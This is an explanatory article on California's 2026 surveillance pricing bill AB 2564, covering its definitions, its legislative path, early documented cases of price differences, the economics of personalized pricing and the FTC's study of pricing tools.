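# California's 2026 bill to ban surveillance pricing (AB 2564)

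## What surveillance pricing is, and how California passes a law

Assembly Bill 2564 was a California bill that would have stopped retailers from using a shopper's personal data to set that shopper's price. Its author, Assemblymember Chris Ward, a San Diego Democrat, spent August 2026 trying to get it to the governor before the session closed. CBS News covered the push in *California lawmaker pushes to ban AI-powered surveillance pricing before legislative deadline*. The Senate passed the bill 22 to 14 on 31 August, the last day for passing bills. The Assembly never held the further vote needed to accept the Senate's changes, so the bill died without reaching Governor Gavin Newsom.

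### A price for one shopper

Surveillance pricing means offering or setting a price for a person or group of people based on personal data. Usually software uses what a company knows about a shopper to estimate her willingness to pay, the highest price she would accept. For example, a supermarket might sell a dozen eggs for $4.39. For the same eggs, its app might show $4.79 to a customer who has bought them every Saturday for two years without looking at another brand, and $3.99 to one who has recently browsed a rival's website.

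Official definitions of the practice differ on whether the seller's purpose matters. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis of the bill, *AB 2564 (Ward)* (2026), describes companies setting prices by a consumer's perceived willingness to pay. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, used the same criterion in August 2026. *Personalized Pricing Raises the Stakes for Ad Practices and Consumer Privacy*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, quotes the FTC's test as "the amount that a company believes an individual consumer is willing to spend".

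The bill had no such element. Under the text of 21 August, which GovBuddy's *AB 2564* (2026) reproduces, it was enough that a retailer used personal data and some kind of data-processing software to set a customized price, whatever the reason. A store that sent an egg coupon to everyone who bought bacon last week, without estimating what they would pay, would have fallen outside the FTC's definition but inside the bill's, and would have needed one of the bill's exemptions.

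The bill's definition of surveillance pricing also covered discounts. In their March letter of support, the bill's sponsors, the advocacy groups Consumer Reports and TechEquity Action, described the practice as using personal data to set a product's price "or the discount offered to a consumer" (Consumer Reports, 2026). The California Chamber of Commerce objected to this in *Setting the Record Straight on AB 2564* (2026), warning that the ban would put costly limits on promotions that shoppers rely on.

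One reason to cover discounts is that a store can use them to charge customers different prices. In the egg example, the store could raise the shelf price to $4.99, then send the Saturday regular a personal coupon for 20 cents and the wavering customer one for a dollar. They would pay $4.79 and $3.99, exactly as before, without a surcharge. State Senator Catherine Blakespear made this argument in the Senate, warning of prices "inflated and then artificially discounted", as Novak (2026) reported in *California's Surveillance Pricing Bill Misses Deadline to Advance to Gov. Newsom's Desk*. The law is hard to draft because a genuine discount from a shelf price of $4.39 that was never inflated takes the same form.

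### Other reasons two people pay different prices

Dynamic pricing changes the price for everyone as demand, supply or time changes. If a shortage pushes the eggs to $4.79 on Saturday, the regular and the browser both pay $4.79. The committee's staff distinguished this from surveillance pricing. Their example of dynamic pricing was the burger chain Wendy's, which appeared for a while to be considering higher menu prices at busy hours. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, a supporter of the bill, argued in *Surveillance Pricing Bill Dies After CA Assembly Buys Into Small Business Fear Mongering* that small shops are much more likely to use dynamic pricing than to buy data and run it through an algorithm. It offered no figures, but the claim is plausible given what the data and software cost.

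Prices can also differ because costs differ. A delivery service might charge more for eggs that travel ten miles than for eggs that travel one. The seller needs the customer's address, which is personal data, to calculate the price, but the price depends on the cost of the trip and not on how badly the customer wants eggs. The bill did not prohibit price differences based on cost.

Group discounts are harder to separate from surveillance pricing. A store that takes 10 percent off for seniors on Wednesdays sells them the eggs for $3.95 because of a personal fact, their age. Read literally, a ban on prices for "a group of consumers" based on personal data would cover this discount. It differs from surveillance pricing because the store posts the rule and everyone who meets it pays the same. Ward's bill therefore exempted discounts for groups including teachers, military personnel, students,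 seniors and residents of an area, on conditions about disclosure and equal terms.

Loyalty offers can fall on either side of the line. A member price of $3.99 for anyone who signs up works like the senior discount. But a loyalty card also records what each member buys, and a supermarket could use that record to send egg coupons only to members who seem likely to stop shopping there, leaving the Saturday regular to pay full price. The bill's sponsors told the committee that companies can now identify loyal customers who will come back without a discount. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that opposed the bill, described the same kind of tracking as a way for a grocery app to send a family discounts based on what it buys every week. Both descriptions can be true of the same program, and most of the later fight over the bill concerned such offers.

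In a random price test, a store shows shoppers different prices for the same item, assigned by chance, and tracks how many buy at each price. This has happened with eggs. The sponsors cited an investigation of the delivery service Instacart in which shoppers at one Safeway in Washington, D.C., saw a dozen Lucerne eggs at five prices, from $3.99 to $4.79. If chance alone assigns the prices, the test doesn't use personal data to set them, so it falls outside the ordinary meaning of surveillance pricing. The bill covered it anyway by adding random variations in online prices to its definition.

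A shopper has almost no way to tell these practices apart. If two people see the same eggs on their phones at $4.79 and $3.99, the cause may be their data, random variation, a delivery charge folded into the price, or a price change between one screen loading and the other. In a 2024 Consumer Watchdog test, two people requested identical rides at the same moment and got fares $5 apart on Lyft and $1 apart on Uber. The group wrote that the reason was unclear. A price gap on its own is weak evidence of surveillance pricing, which limits what many of the best-known cases can prove.

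### "Surveillance" or "personalized"

Retailers prefer the terms "personalized pricing" or sometimes "bespoke pricing" because, Novak reports, they often use personal data to lower what a customer pays. In its letter to the committee, Chamber of Progress objected that the word "surveillance" suggests companies are charging individuals more, and said there was no conclusive evidence of that.

Economists used the milder name, "personalized pricing", well before AB 2564 was introduced, so it isn't just a lobbyists' term. The committee's footnotes cite a 2020 journal article titled "Competitive Personalized Pricing" and work on "personalised pricing" by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries.

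The FTC called the practice "surveillance pricing" under Joe Biden and calls it "personalized pricing" under Donald Trump. Novak (2026) traced the change in *Trump's FTC Wants You to Call Surveillance Pricing 'Personalized Pricing'*, after the agency asked for comment on a new policy statement that August. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) lists the current chair, Andrew Ferguson, among the critics of the older term, along with businesses and pricing experts. Consumer Reports acknowledged in its letter that people sometimes call the practice "personalized" pricing. Both terms describe the same conduct, and the choice between them mostly reflects whether the speaker expects prices to rise or fall. In Anita Chabria's column *'Surveillance pricing' is legal gouging. Legislators don't seem to care* (2026), Roger White, an economist at Whittier College, said that whether the practice is good or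 bad "depends on which side of the transaction you're on".

### What counts as personal information

The bill borrowed its definition of personal information from the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), a 2018 law that voters amended in 2020 through Proposition 24. The CCPA lets Californians find out what data businesses hold on them, have it deleted, and forbid its sale. Its definition covers any information, with or without a name attached, that identifies, describes or relates to a particular consumer or household, or that someone could reasonably link to one, even indirectly.

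The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set out the statute's examples:

- names, postal and email addresses, account names, IP addresses and other online identifiers
- records of what a person has bought, obtained or merely considered buying
- browsing and search history
- geolocation
- biometric data, and information about a person's job
- audio, visual, thermal and even olfactory information

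The definition of personal information covers almost everything a store could use to tell one online customer from another. When someone orders eggs through a grocery app, it includes her email address, her phone's identifier, her purchase of a carton last Saturday, the organic eggs she looked at but did not buy, and the signal that places her in the store's parking lot.

Ward based the ban on the CCPA's wide definition, under the label "personally identifiable information", rather than on its narrower category of sensitive personal information. The narrower category includes precise location, health and genetic data, race, religion, union membership and the contents of messages. If Ward had used it, the ban would not have covered ordinary purchase history, and so would have excluded many grocery coupons. It would also have excluded the Saturday regular's $4.79, which the store worked out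 from her past orders. Chamber of Progress objected that, by using the wide definition, the bill treated a grocer who sends a family a coupon based on its purchase history like a company that inflates a price based on browsing history.

The CCPA does not itself determine what a store may charge. A coalition of groups supporting the bill told the committee in March 2026 that no federal or state law prohibited companies from using the data they collect to charge individuals different prices. Opponents answered that the bill would contradict the CCPA by adding new consent and disclosure rules to it. The staff disagreed, writing that Proposition 24 made the act a minimum standard that the Legislature can build on by majority vote, as long as the change furthers the act's purposes. The bill ended with a declaration that it furthered those purposes.

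### From introduction to signature

California's Legislature has an 80-member Assembly and a 40-member Senate, and it works in two-year sessions. A bill that stalls in the first year can resume in the second, but nothing carries over into the next session. In the 2025–2026 session, several stalled bills resumed in 2026, according to Rindala Alajaji (2026) in *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento*, a review for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Ward introduced his first surveillance pricing bill, AB 446, in 2025 and AB 2564 on 20 February 2026.

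A new bill goes to one or more policy committees, which specialize by subject. They hold hearings, propose amendments, and either send the bill on or hold it, in which case it dies. AB 2564 had to pass a privacy committee and a judiciary committee in each house.

If a bill would cost the state money, the Legislature's lawyers mark it "fiscal", and it must also go to the Appropriations Committee of whichever house has it, according to Chris Micheli's *CA Legislative Explainer* (2024). If the expected cost passes a threshold, the committee puts the bill on its suspense file. The thresholds are $150,000 in the Assembly and $50,000 in the Senate, according to Micheli's *Frequently Asked Questions about Actions by Appropriations Committees* (2024). These are small sums in a state budget, so many bills go on the file. The committee later considers them all together and decides which go to the floor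 and which stop. It can also require changes before it releases a bill. In 2025, the Senate Appropriations Committee limited AB 446 to grocery stores this way. AB 2564 spent about two weeks on the Assembly's suspense file in the spring of 2026 and came off it. By August the bill was no longer marked fiscal, and LegiScan's *CA AB2564* (2026), a log of every action on the bill, shows no stop at Senate Appropriations.

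An author can still pull back a bill that is ready for the floor. ACLU California Action's *Glossary of Terms* describes the inactive file as the place for floor-ready bills that members have temporarily set aside. A bill goes there at its author's request or through a procedural motion. Ward's first bill went to the inactive file because he was unwilling to proceed with it after the Senate committee narrowed it.

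To pass, an ordinary bill needs votes from a majority of all the seats in each house, which is 41 in the Assembly and 21 in the Senate. The threshold stays the same however many members are present, so not voting hurts a bill as much as voting no, but leaves no vote against it on the legislator's record. AB 2564 passed the Assembly on 27 May by 42 votes to 21, with 17 members not voting, and received 22 votes in the Senate. Both totals were one more than the bill needed.

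If the second house amends a bill, the bill returns to the house where it began for a concurrence vote, in which members accept or refuse the amendments as they stand. *UNFINISHED BUSINESS* (2026), the California State Assembly's agenda for such bills, lists the required number of votes as 41, the same as for passage. Ward therefore needed 41 Assembly votes a second time, for a text the Senate had amended three times. The bill would have failed if he had lost two of his 42 supporters from May without replacing them.

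In 2026 the California State Assembly listed 14 August as the last day for fiscal committees to report bills and 21 August as the last day for floor amendments. The Senate last amended AB 2564 on 21 August. The state constitution gave each house until 31 August to pass ordinary bills, including AB 2564. Some other measures can pass later, and the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Summary* (2026) shows both houses finishing a budget bill on 1 September.

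Once both houses have passed a bill in the same form, it goes to the governor, who had until 30 September to sign or veto bills passed in August 2026. The Secretary of State gives a signed bill a chapter number, and it usually takes effect the following 1 January. Two-thirds of each house can override a veto. A bill still waiting for concurrence when the session ends does not go to the governor. Anyone who wants to revive the idea has to introduce a new bill in the next session, which opens on 7 December 2026, and take it back to the first policy committee.

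## Early cases and the economics of personal prices, 2012 to early 2025

For AB 2564's first hearing, in March 2026, the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection collected cases in which journalists or academics had found price differences between shoppers. Besides the Instacart tests, there were five: hotel listings on Orbitz, tutoring from the Princeton Review, the Target app, Uber and Lyft fares in Chicago, and hotel rooms priced for San Franciscans. They are weaker evidence of surveillance pricing than the list suggests. The Orbitz case involved no difference in price, and the tutoring and ride prices depended on the neighborhood. Only the Target prices and the hotel prices for San Franciscans depended on data from the shopper's own device, and in both cases that data was her location. None of the five investigations found a company using a person's purchase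 history to estimate what she would pay.

### Pricier hotels, same prices

Orbitz, a travel booking site, found in 2011 that Mac users spent $20 to $30 more a night on hotels than Windows PC users, when the average booking on the site was around $100 a night. Mac users were also 40 percent more likely to book a four- or five-star hotel. Orbitz began using these findings in the formula that ranks its search results, Mattioli reported in *On Orbitz, Mac Users Steered to Pricier Hotels* (Wall Street Journal, June 2012).

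The Journal ran the same searches on both kinds of computer. The results were identical for Las Vegas, Orlando, Philadelphia and Boston. The hotels on the Mac's first page were about 11 percent more expensive overall for Miami Beach and 13 percent more expensive for Baton Rouge. A New York search listed more expensive hotels for the Mac, but only after the first 20 results.

Orbitz executives said they never showed the same room to different users at different prices, and that anyone could sort the list by price. Nothing in the Journal's tests contradicted them, so this was steering. Verdict's *The Orbitz Controversy* (2012) quotes chief executive Barney Harford as saying that 90 percent of customers booked from the first page of results and 25 percent booked the top result. A Mac user who trusted the ranking could therefore spend more without any hotel raising its price. A ban on customized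 prices would not cover this, because each room's price stayed the same for everyone.

In 2012, Orbitz also considered which site a visitor came from when choosing which hotels to show first. It treated someone arriving from Kayak, a price comparison site, as possibly more sensitive to price than someone arriving from TripAdvisor, a review site.

### Prices that depend on the neighborhood

The Princeton Review, a test preparation company, asked website visitors for a ZIP code before quoting a price for online SAT tutoring. Christian Haigh, a Harvard undergraduate, noticed in 2015 that the price varied by ZIP code. He and three fellow students then collected prices for 32,989 ZIP codes. Their paper, *Price Discrimination in The Princeton Review's Online SAT Tutoring Service*, reported that the cheapest package cost $2,760 in 74 percent of them, $3,000 in 18 percent and $3,240 in the rest.

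Reporters then gathered their own data and compared it with census figures. ProPublica's *Asians Nearly Twice as Likely to Get Higher Price from Princeton Review* found four prices for the top package, from $6,600 to $8,400. Areas with a high density of Asian residents were 1.8 times as likely to get a higher price, regardless of income. The whole New York City area got the highest price, including a ZIP code in Flushing, Queens, where 70.5 percent of residents were Asian and the median household income was $41,884. Affluent parts of Dallas got the lowest price.

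The committee summarized the result as Asian customers being nearly twice as likely to receive a higher price. That is accurate, but the company did not need to know anyone's ethnicity to produce this result, and everyone who entered the same ZIP code saw the same price. The Princeton Review said its prices followed local costs and competition, since its tutors typically lived near their students. The Harvard students replied that online tutoring should draw on the same tutors wherever the customer lives. Outsiders cannot determine which account is right without the company's cost records. Under either account, the price was based on place, but the distinction between that and a personal price is less clear in law than in ordinary speech because the CCPA counts a postal address as personal information.

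Ride-hailing fares raise a similar problem on a much larger scale. Chicago requires the companies to publish anonymized trip records. *Disparate Impact of Artificial Intelligence Bias in Ridehailing Economy’s Price Discrimination Algorithms* (Pandey and Caliskan, 2020) analyzes some 68 million of the roughly 100 million trips recorded from November 2018 to September 2019, excluding shared rides and incomplete records. It compares the average fare per mile in census tracts, areas of roughly 1,200 to 8,000 people, by the makeup of their populations.

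They measured differences in fares with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. They calculated *d* at many cutoffs, for example by comparing tracts above and below 20 percent non-white, and took a weighted average. Fares per mile were higher for trips ending in tracts with more non-white residents (*d* = 0.32) and in poorer tracts (0.28). They were also higher for trips ending in tracts with younger residents, where the difference was more than twice as large (0.69).

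These records contain nothing about individual riders and do not identify the company, so they cannot show that anyone got a personal price. Trips in poorer and less white neighborhoods took longer per mile, which explains part of the difference because the apps charge for time. But demand there was lower, which should have lowered fares. Pandey and Caliskan suspected a shortage of drivers but could not check, because the companies do not publish where they send drivers.

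Taxi fares from the same months showed no significant link to a neighborhood's race or poverty, which suggests that distance and traffic do not fully explain the differences in rideshare fares. But the taxi data was rough, and before cleaning it included a fare of about $90,000 a mile. Speed and demand affected rideshare fares most, according to GW Today's *Rideshare Users Pay More in Low-Income and Minority Neighborhoods*, a summary from Caliskan's university. The study is best read as evidence that dynamic pricing can affect some groups more than others. The committee's staff conceded that they could not distinguish the effects of market forces from those of algorithmic bias in this case.

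### Prices that follow the phone

A customer at a Minnesota Target bought an electric shaver for $99.99, then went out to her car and saw it for $69.99 in the Target app. When she went back inside to complain, the app showed $99.99 again. She told the local television station KARE 11, which checked the app prices of ten randomly chosen products from the far end of a Target parking lot and then inside the store. Four prices went up inside, according to the station's report, *The Target app price switch*. A watch band rose by $2, a Shark vacuum by $40, a child's car seat by $72 and a Dyson vacuum by $148. The station found no such changes in the apps of Macy's, Best Buy or Walmart. Business Insider repeated the Target test on more than 20 items, and nearly half changed price, according to Pulse Ghana.

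Target said that its app showed store prices in the store and online prices elsewhere, and that the company would match the lower price on request. George John, a marketing professor at the University of Minnesota, thought Target had another reason. He told the station that a shopper who has already driven to the store has shown that she means to buy, so the seller has less reason to offer her a deal. Both explanations fit the test because they predict the same prices. The price depended on personal data, because the app read the phone's location, and the switching stopped if the customer turned location access off. But the same two prices applied to everyone, depending on where they were.

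Target soon labeled each price "online" or "in-store", though KARE 11 reported that some prices would still change when a shopper entered the store. California prosecutors later included the practice in a wider case about overcharging. CDFA's *Settlement* (2022), a notice from the state's Department of Food and Agriculture, reproduces the judgment of March 2022. Target paid $5 million in civil penalties without admitting wrongdoing. A seven-year compliance program bars it from using geofencing (software that reacts when a phone crosses a set boundary) to raise an advertised online price, or switch it to the store price, solely because of the user's location. According to the Star Tribune, Target said at the time that geofencing no longer affected its prices.

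The prosecutors relied on California's existing laws against misleading advertising, unfair competition and charging more than the advertised price. So they could already use state law against a seller that hid a location-based price change, but it would have been harder to use against one that disclosed it.

The hotel case comes closest to what the bill's supporters describe. A reporter for SFGATE, a San Francisco news site, looked up hotel rooms in Manhattan while changing his browser, operating system, cookies and IP address, which identifies an internet connection and its approximate location. Prices fell when he switched from a Bay Area IP address to one in Phoenix or Kansas City. Boing Boing's *San Franciscans pay hundreds more for hotel rooms* (2025), which covered the investigation on 13 January 2025, gives the widest gap as $829 a night from San Francisco and $318 from the other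 two cities, for the same room and dates.

An IP address is personal information under the CCPA, so this price changed with personal data (whether the bill would have covered hotel rooms is a separate question). It is much less certain how common the practice is. Boing Boing wrote that booking sites "systematically inflate prices" for Bay Area users, but the committee's summary describes only two instances. Haigh, the Harvard student, looked for the practice in 2015 by comparing hotel prices from locations around the world, and told ProPublica that he wasn't finding much. The SFGATE result also doesn't show why the prices differed. A booking site might have judged San Franciscans to be rich, or a hotel might have been running a promotion in the Midwest.

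A 2014 study by Hannak and colleagues looked for such differences more systematically and found some form of personalization on 9 of 16 shopping and travel sites, according to *Personalized Pricing and Competition* (Rhodes and Zhou, 2024). That count includes steering as well as different prices for the same item. Personal prices are hard to detect partly because sellers have a reason to hide them. Rhodes and Zhou note that sellers often offer personal prices as discounts by email or app, which customers resent less than surcharges.

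### One seller and five shoppers

Whether such prices hurt shoppers overall depends on how good the seller's data is and whether the seller has rivals. In the simplest case, there is one seller, and five shoppers each want one unit of an item that costs the seller $1. They value it at $10, $8, $6, $4 and $2.

If the seller must charge everyone the same price, it can try each of those values in turn:

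- At $10 it sells one unit and makes $9.
- At $8 it sells two and makes $14.
- At $6 it sells three and makes $15.
- At $4 it sells four and makes $12.
- At $2 it sells five and makes $5.

So it charges $6. The $10 shopper gets $4 more in value than she pays and the $8 shopper gets $2 more, so the total consumer surplus is $6. The $4 and $2 shoppers don't buy, even though both value the item above its cost.

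Now suppose the seller knows each shopper's value exactly and charges it. Economists call this first-degree, or perfect, price discrimination. All five shoppers buy, profit rises to $25, and consumer surplus falls to zero. The $10 shopper pays $4 more than before and the $8 shopper pays $2 more. The $4 and $2 shoppers can now buy, but they gain nothing because each pays exactly what the item is worth to her. Of the extra $10 in profit, $6 comes from charging the $10 and $8 shoppers more, and $4 comes from the new sales to the $4 and $2 shoppers.

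The committee's staff went too far in describing surveillance pricing as "an example of perfect price discrimination", because no retailer knows exactly how much each customer would pay. Rhodes and Zhou treat such perfect knowledge as a limit that firms may approach but never reach, and errors in what firms know change the result considerably.

Suppose the seller's estimate of each shopper's value is $1 too high half the time and $1 too low the other half. If it charges its estimate, the price is too high for half the shoppers, and they don't buy. Its average profit is $10, less than it would earn by charging everyone $6. If it instead charges $1 less than its estimate, everyone buys, and each shopper pays either her full value or $2 less. Average profit is then $20, even counting the occasional sale to the $2 shopper at a loss.

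| Shopper's value | Single price | Perfect personal price | Average personal price with $1 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $6 | $10 | $9 |
| $8 | $6 | $8 | $7 |
| $6 | $6 | $6 | $5 |
| $4 | does not buy | $4 | $3 |
| $2 | does not buy | $2 | $1 |
| **Profit** | $15 | $25 | $20 |
| **Consumer surplus** | $6 | $0 | $5 |

With errors, three of the five shoppers each gain $1 compared with the single price, while the $10 and $8 shoppers lose $4 between them. Shoppers as a group therefore lose $1, although most of them are better off. People can disagree about whether these prices help shoppers, depending on whether they count the shoppers who gain or add up the dollars gained and lost.

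A seller's data may also be accurate but too coarse to do more than sort shoppers into two groups. Charging the groups different prices is called third-degree price discrimination. If the seller can separate the $10 and $8 shoppers from the rest, its best prices are $8 for them, up from the single price of $6, and $4 for the others. Profit is $20 and consumer surplus drops from $6 to $4. If its data instead separates the $4 and $2 shoppers from the other three, the best prices are $4 for those two and $6 for the others. Nobody pays more than under the single price, one more shopper can buy, and consumer surplus stays at $6.

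A ban that restored the single price would reverse these changes. In the perfect case, the $10 and $8 shoppers would pay $6 again, and the $4 and $2 shoppers would drop out of the market.

Willingness to pay reflects need and the lack of alternatives as well as income, so the $10 shopper isn't necessarily richer than the $2 shopper. Industry arguments for personalized pricing often assume that she is. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, told the committee that personalized pricing can direct savings to the consumers who benefit most. The committee's staff gave a hypothetical example of a new parent buying diapers late at night in an unfamiliar 24-hour store. Software could infer that she is desperate and charge her more, whatever her income.

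### What a rival changes

All of this assumes that the shoppers have nowhere else to go. If an identical store across the street sells the same item, also at a cost of $1, knowing that a shopper values it at $10 is useless, because the stores can undercut each other until the price reaches $1. Chamber of Progress made this argument to the committee, saying that a retailer who used data to overcharge would lose the sale to a competitor. But real stores are not identical. People prefer one because it is closer or because they know where everything is, and a store that can measure that preference can charge for it.

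The standard model of personal prices comes from Jacques-François Thisse and Xavier Vives in 1988, and Rhodes and Zhou describe and extend it. Two stores stand at opposite ends of a street of length 1. Shoppers live evenly spread along the street and like a store less the farther away it is. The model assumes that everyone buys from one of the stores and that the goods cost nothing to produce. If each store must charge all shoppers the same price, both charge 1.

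Suppose the stores set personal prices and a shopper lives a tenth of the way along the street, near the first store. The second store will offer her the item for as little as its cost, which is zero. The first store can then charge no more than the value she puts on being closer to it, which is 0.8. A shopper four-tenths of the way along pays only 0.2. Every shopper pays less than the single price of 1, except those right next to a store, who pay the same. A store with a single price has to give its loyal customers any cut it makes to win over people in the middle of the street. Personal prices let it cut the price only for the shoppers it wants to win over, so each store goes after the other's customers and both earn less.

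This result is fragile. If more people live near the middle of the street, the single price is lower because there are more undecided shoppers to compete for. If the density at the midpoint doubles, the single price falls to 0.5. The personal prices do not change, so the shopper a tenth of the way along now pays 0.8 instead of 0.5, while the one at four-tenths still saves money. Personal prices then hurt loyal customers while helping undecided ones, much as the bill's sponsors feared.

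Rhodes and Zhou then generalize the model to any number of firms. Each firm sells one product at the same cost, no product is better on average than another, and each consumer buys at most one unit. With personal prices, every firm knows exactly what each consumer thinks of every product. They find that the outcome depends on market coverage, the share of consumers who buy something when prices are uniform. If everyone buys, personal prices raise total consumer surplus and lower profits, as long as relatively few consumers have strong preferences. If coverage is low enough, personal prices lower total consumer surplus and raise profits.

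One reason for the reversal is that, as costs rise, some consumers find only one product worth buying. The firm that makes it has no rival for those customers, so perfect data lets it take their whole surplus, as in the five-shopper example. Another reason is that competing firms pass on a cost increase in full under personal pricing but absorb part of it under uniform pricing.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, has argued that the high-coverage case applies to groceries because nearly everyone buys them. But that doesn't make coverage high for every item in the store. Many people never buy organic eggs, for example, and some shoppers have only one supermarket within reach. The model also assumes that all the firms have the data.

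That last assumption matters a great deal. Rhodes and Zhou find that consumers can be worse off when only some firms can personalize prices than when all firms do or none do. They suggest that requiring a firm with superior data to share it with competitors, or barring that firm from personalizing prices, can sometimes help consumers. AB 2564 took the second approach but applied it to every retailer.

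The committee's staff drew a similar concern from "Competitive Personalized Pricing", a 2020 article by Zhijun Chen, Chongwoo Choe and Noriaki Matsushima. The article builds on the Thisse and Vives model and examines what happens when consumers can manage their identities to avoid exploitation. The staff concluded from it that personal pricing can lower prices when competition is strong, but only if firms have equal access to data and use it solely for pricing. A firm with better data can instead use it to target discounts and recommendations that make customers loyal. Loyal customers are expensive for rivals to win, so competition weakens and prices rise.

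Even when firms have equal data, consumers can be worse off if the firms also use identical software. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) models two firms that each use an algorithm to predict demand and set prices. As the algorithms' predictions become more correlated, the firms quote the same price more often and consumer welfare falls. If one store's software wrongly predicts that a bargain hunter will pay a high price, she can buy for less at the other store, unless its software makes the same mistake.

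### What field data show

The best-known field experiment took place at ZipRecruiter, a website where employers pay to advertise jobs, with help from the company's pricing team (Dubé and Misra 2017). In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, Dubé and Misra (2022) randomly assigned prices to learn how different customers responded, trained a machine learning model on the results to set personal prices, and then tested those prices. Raising the company's uniform price to the most profitable level would increase profit by 55 percent, and personalizing prices would add another 19 percent. Total consumer surplus fell under personal prices, but more than 60 percent of customers were better off.

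The result matches the five-shopper example with errors, in which three of the five shoppers gain but the group loses overall. It does not fully support either side of the AB 2564 debate. Some customers saved money, so personal pricing does not leave every shopper with nothing, but others paid enough extra to outweigh those savings, so data does not serve only to hand out discounts. The result comes from one company's prices for employers, and it cannot show what happens once rivals respond or customers learn to hide the details that raise their price.

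Research on ride-hailing reached similar conclusions. *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?*, in Microeconomic Insights, summarizes simulations in which personalized fares raised the platform's profit by about 8 percent and drivers' profit by 13 percent. Consumer surplus fell by 2 to 3 percent, yet 62.5 percent of riders were better off, because the losses fell on those willing to pay more for a short wait. The researchers attributed most of the harm to market power rather than to personal data. When they based fares only on how much riders minded waiting, consumer surplus did not change. They got comparable results using estimated wait times and no consumer data, which suggests that a platform could keep some of the benefit without tracking anyone.

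Sellers gain more from personal prices when they have more detailed data. Benjamin Shiller estimated in 2020 that Netflix could raise its profit by about 13 percent by basing prices on customers' web browsing, while demographic data alone would add almost nothing, according to Rhodes and Zhou. If the same holds for retailers, the early cases are a poor guide to pricing with more detailed data, because a ZIP code or the make of a computer is closer to demographics than to a browsing history. A company with only such crude data had little reason to build its pricing around it.

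Limiting which data a seller may use has mixed effects too. *Non-Discriminatory Personalized Pricing* (2025) models a seller that knows each consumer's type but must obey a non-discrimination rule, which in effect stops it from using some of what it knows. Consumers who place a middling value on the product pay less than the most they would be willing to pay. Those with the highest values still pay their maximum, and some with low values cannot buy, even though they would pay enough to cover the seller's cost. Such a rule would address the complaint about the Princeton Review's prices more directly than a ban on personal pricing, but it would hurt some of the shoppers least willing to pay.

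Measuring harm after the fact is also difficult. *Price Discrimination and Revealed Consumer Welfare* (2026) shows that market data on a seller that charges different groups different prices would give an investigator a range for the change in consumer surplus, and it provides formulas for the upper and lower ends. In the five-shopper example, sales records at the single price would show that three people bought at $6, but not that one of them would have paid $10 and so loses the most under personal prices.

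## The Federal Trade Commission's study of pricing tools, 2024 to 2026

Reporters and academics had to compare what different shoppers saw to work out how companies set prices, but the FTC could demand the companies' own documents. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the commission order a company to answer written questions about its business and practices, even if nobody suspects it of breaking the law. The commission may publish what it learns but must first aggregate or anonymize trade secrets and confidential business information, so outsiders usually cannot tell which company a finding comes from.

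On 23 July 2024, the commissioners voted unanimously to use this power to study surveillance pricing, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *FTC to Study "Surveillance Pricing"*. The National Law Review's *FTC Issues Orders to Eight Companies Seeking Information About Surveillance Pricing* (2024) lists the recipients: Mastercard, JPMorgan Chase, the consultancies Accenture and McKinsey, and the software companies Revionics, Bloomreach, PROS and Task Software. The FTC chose them as middlemen whose tools other businesses use to set prices or profile customers. An FTC official told reporters that the agency was not accusing any of the eight of bad practices, according to AdExchanger's *The FTC Orders Companies To Disclose Info On Surveillance Pricing*.

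The orders were so broad that the study's results were later easy to misread. They covered any product that a vendor had used, or only marketed, for setting individual consumers' prices from data such as location or purchase history. They also covered any product for grouping or profiling consumers, even if it had nothing to do with prices.

### What the staff published

The FTC's staff released their first findings on 17 January 2025, three days before the Biden administration ended, in *FTC Surveillance Pricing 6(b) Study: Research Summaries* (2025). The ten-page paper draws on documents from six of the eight firms, all except JPMorgan Chase and Task Software. The staff cautioned that they were still gathering information and were not suggesting anyone had broken the law. Redactions hide the vendor documents that most of the findings rely on.

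Some of the tools were much more personal than others. One tool might use combined sales data on eggs or halal meat to set prices for a group of stores, while another might track one person's browsing and purchases in real time to determine whether she gets a promotion. Some vendors disputed that their tools set individual prices.

The staff illustrated all this with hypothetical examples. Only one of the six labeled as use cases clearly involves a retailer showing different prices for the same product. In that example, an office supplies chain sets each store's prices after looking at nearby competitors, and its website shows visitors the prices at their nearest store. The Princeton Review's ZIP code prices worked much the same way.

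### How a pricing tool works

The staff did not describe any single product from start to finish, but another of their examples can show how the parts fit together. In it, a pharmacy leaves its regular customers out of a promotion on over-the-counter medicine because it infers they will buy anyway, and sends discount codes to infrequent buyers who may stop shopping there.

The pharmacy's software uses data from the pharmacy's own records, such as past purchases, birthdays and loyalty accounts. The FTC's staff found that clients often supply this data themselves instead of buying it from the vendor. Code on the pharmacy's website can also record a visitor's IP address, device and language setting, how far she scrolls, whether she highlights a product's name with her mouse, and what she puts in her cart but doesn't buy. The pharmacy can add information from data brokers, review sites and booking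 systems.

The software then has to work out which records belong to the same shopper. It can link them through an email address she gives at checkout or, if it has no such detail, through a browser cookie. It keeps adding to the resulting profile, and what she does at a touchscreen in a store can affect the promotions she gets weeks later.

Next, the tool sorts or scores customers. According to the staff, some vendors measured "loyalty" by how often a customer shopped and how much they had spent in total. Other scores predicted how much revenue a customer would bring in over time, or how likely a group of customers was to buy within the next month. A tool might also infer that a customer who sorts products from lowest to highest price is short of money. The vendors' documents did not fully explain how they made some of these inferences, so the accuracy of those inferences is hard to judge.

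The pharmacy can now estimate how each kind of customer responds to price. Suppose a pack of allergy tablets sells for $20 and costs the pharmacy $12, and the pharmacy is considering a $4 coupon. The expected profit from a customer is the chance that she buys, multiplied by the price minus the cost. With some invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

| Customer | Chance of buying at $20 | Expected profit | Chance of buying at $16 | Expected profit |
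|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 90% | $7.20 | 95% | $3.80 |
| Occasional | 20% | $1.60 | 60% | $2.40 |

The pharmacy sends the coupon only to occasional customers, because the coupon makes money on them but would lose money on regular customers, who would probably have bought the tablets anyway.

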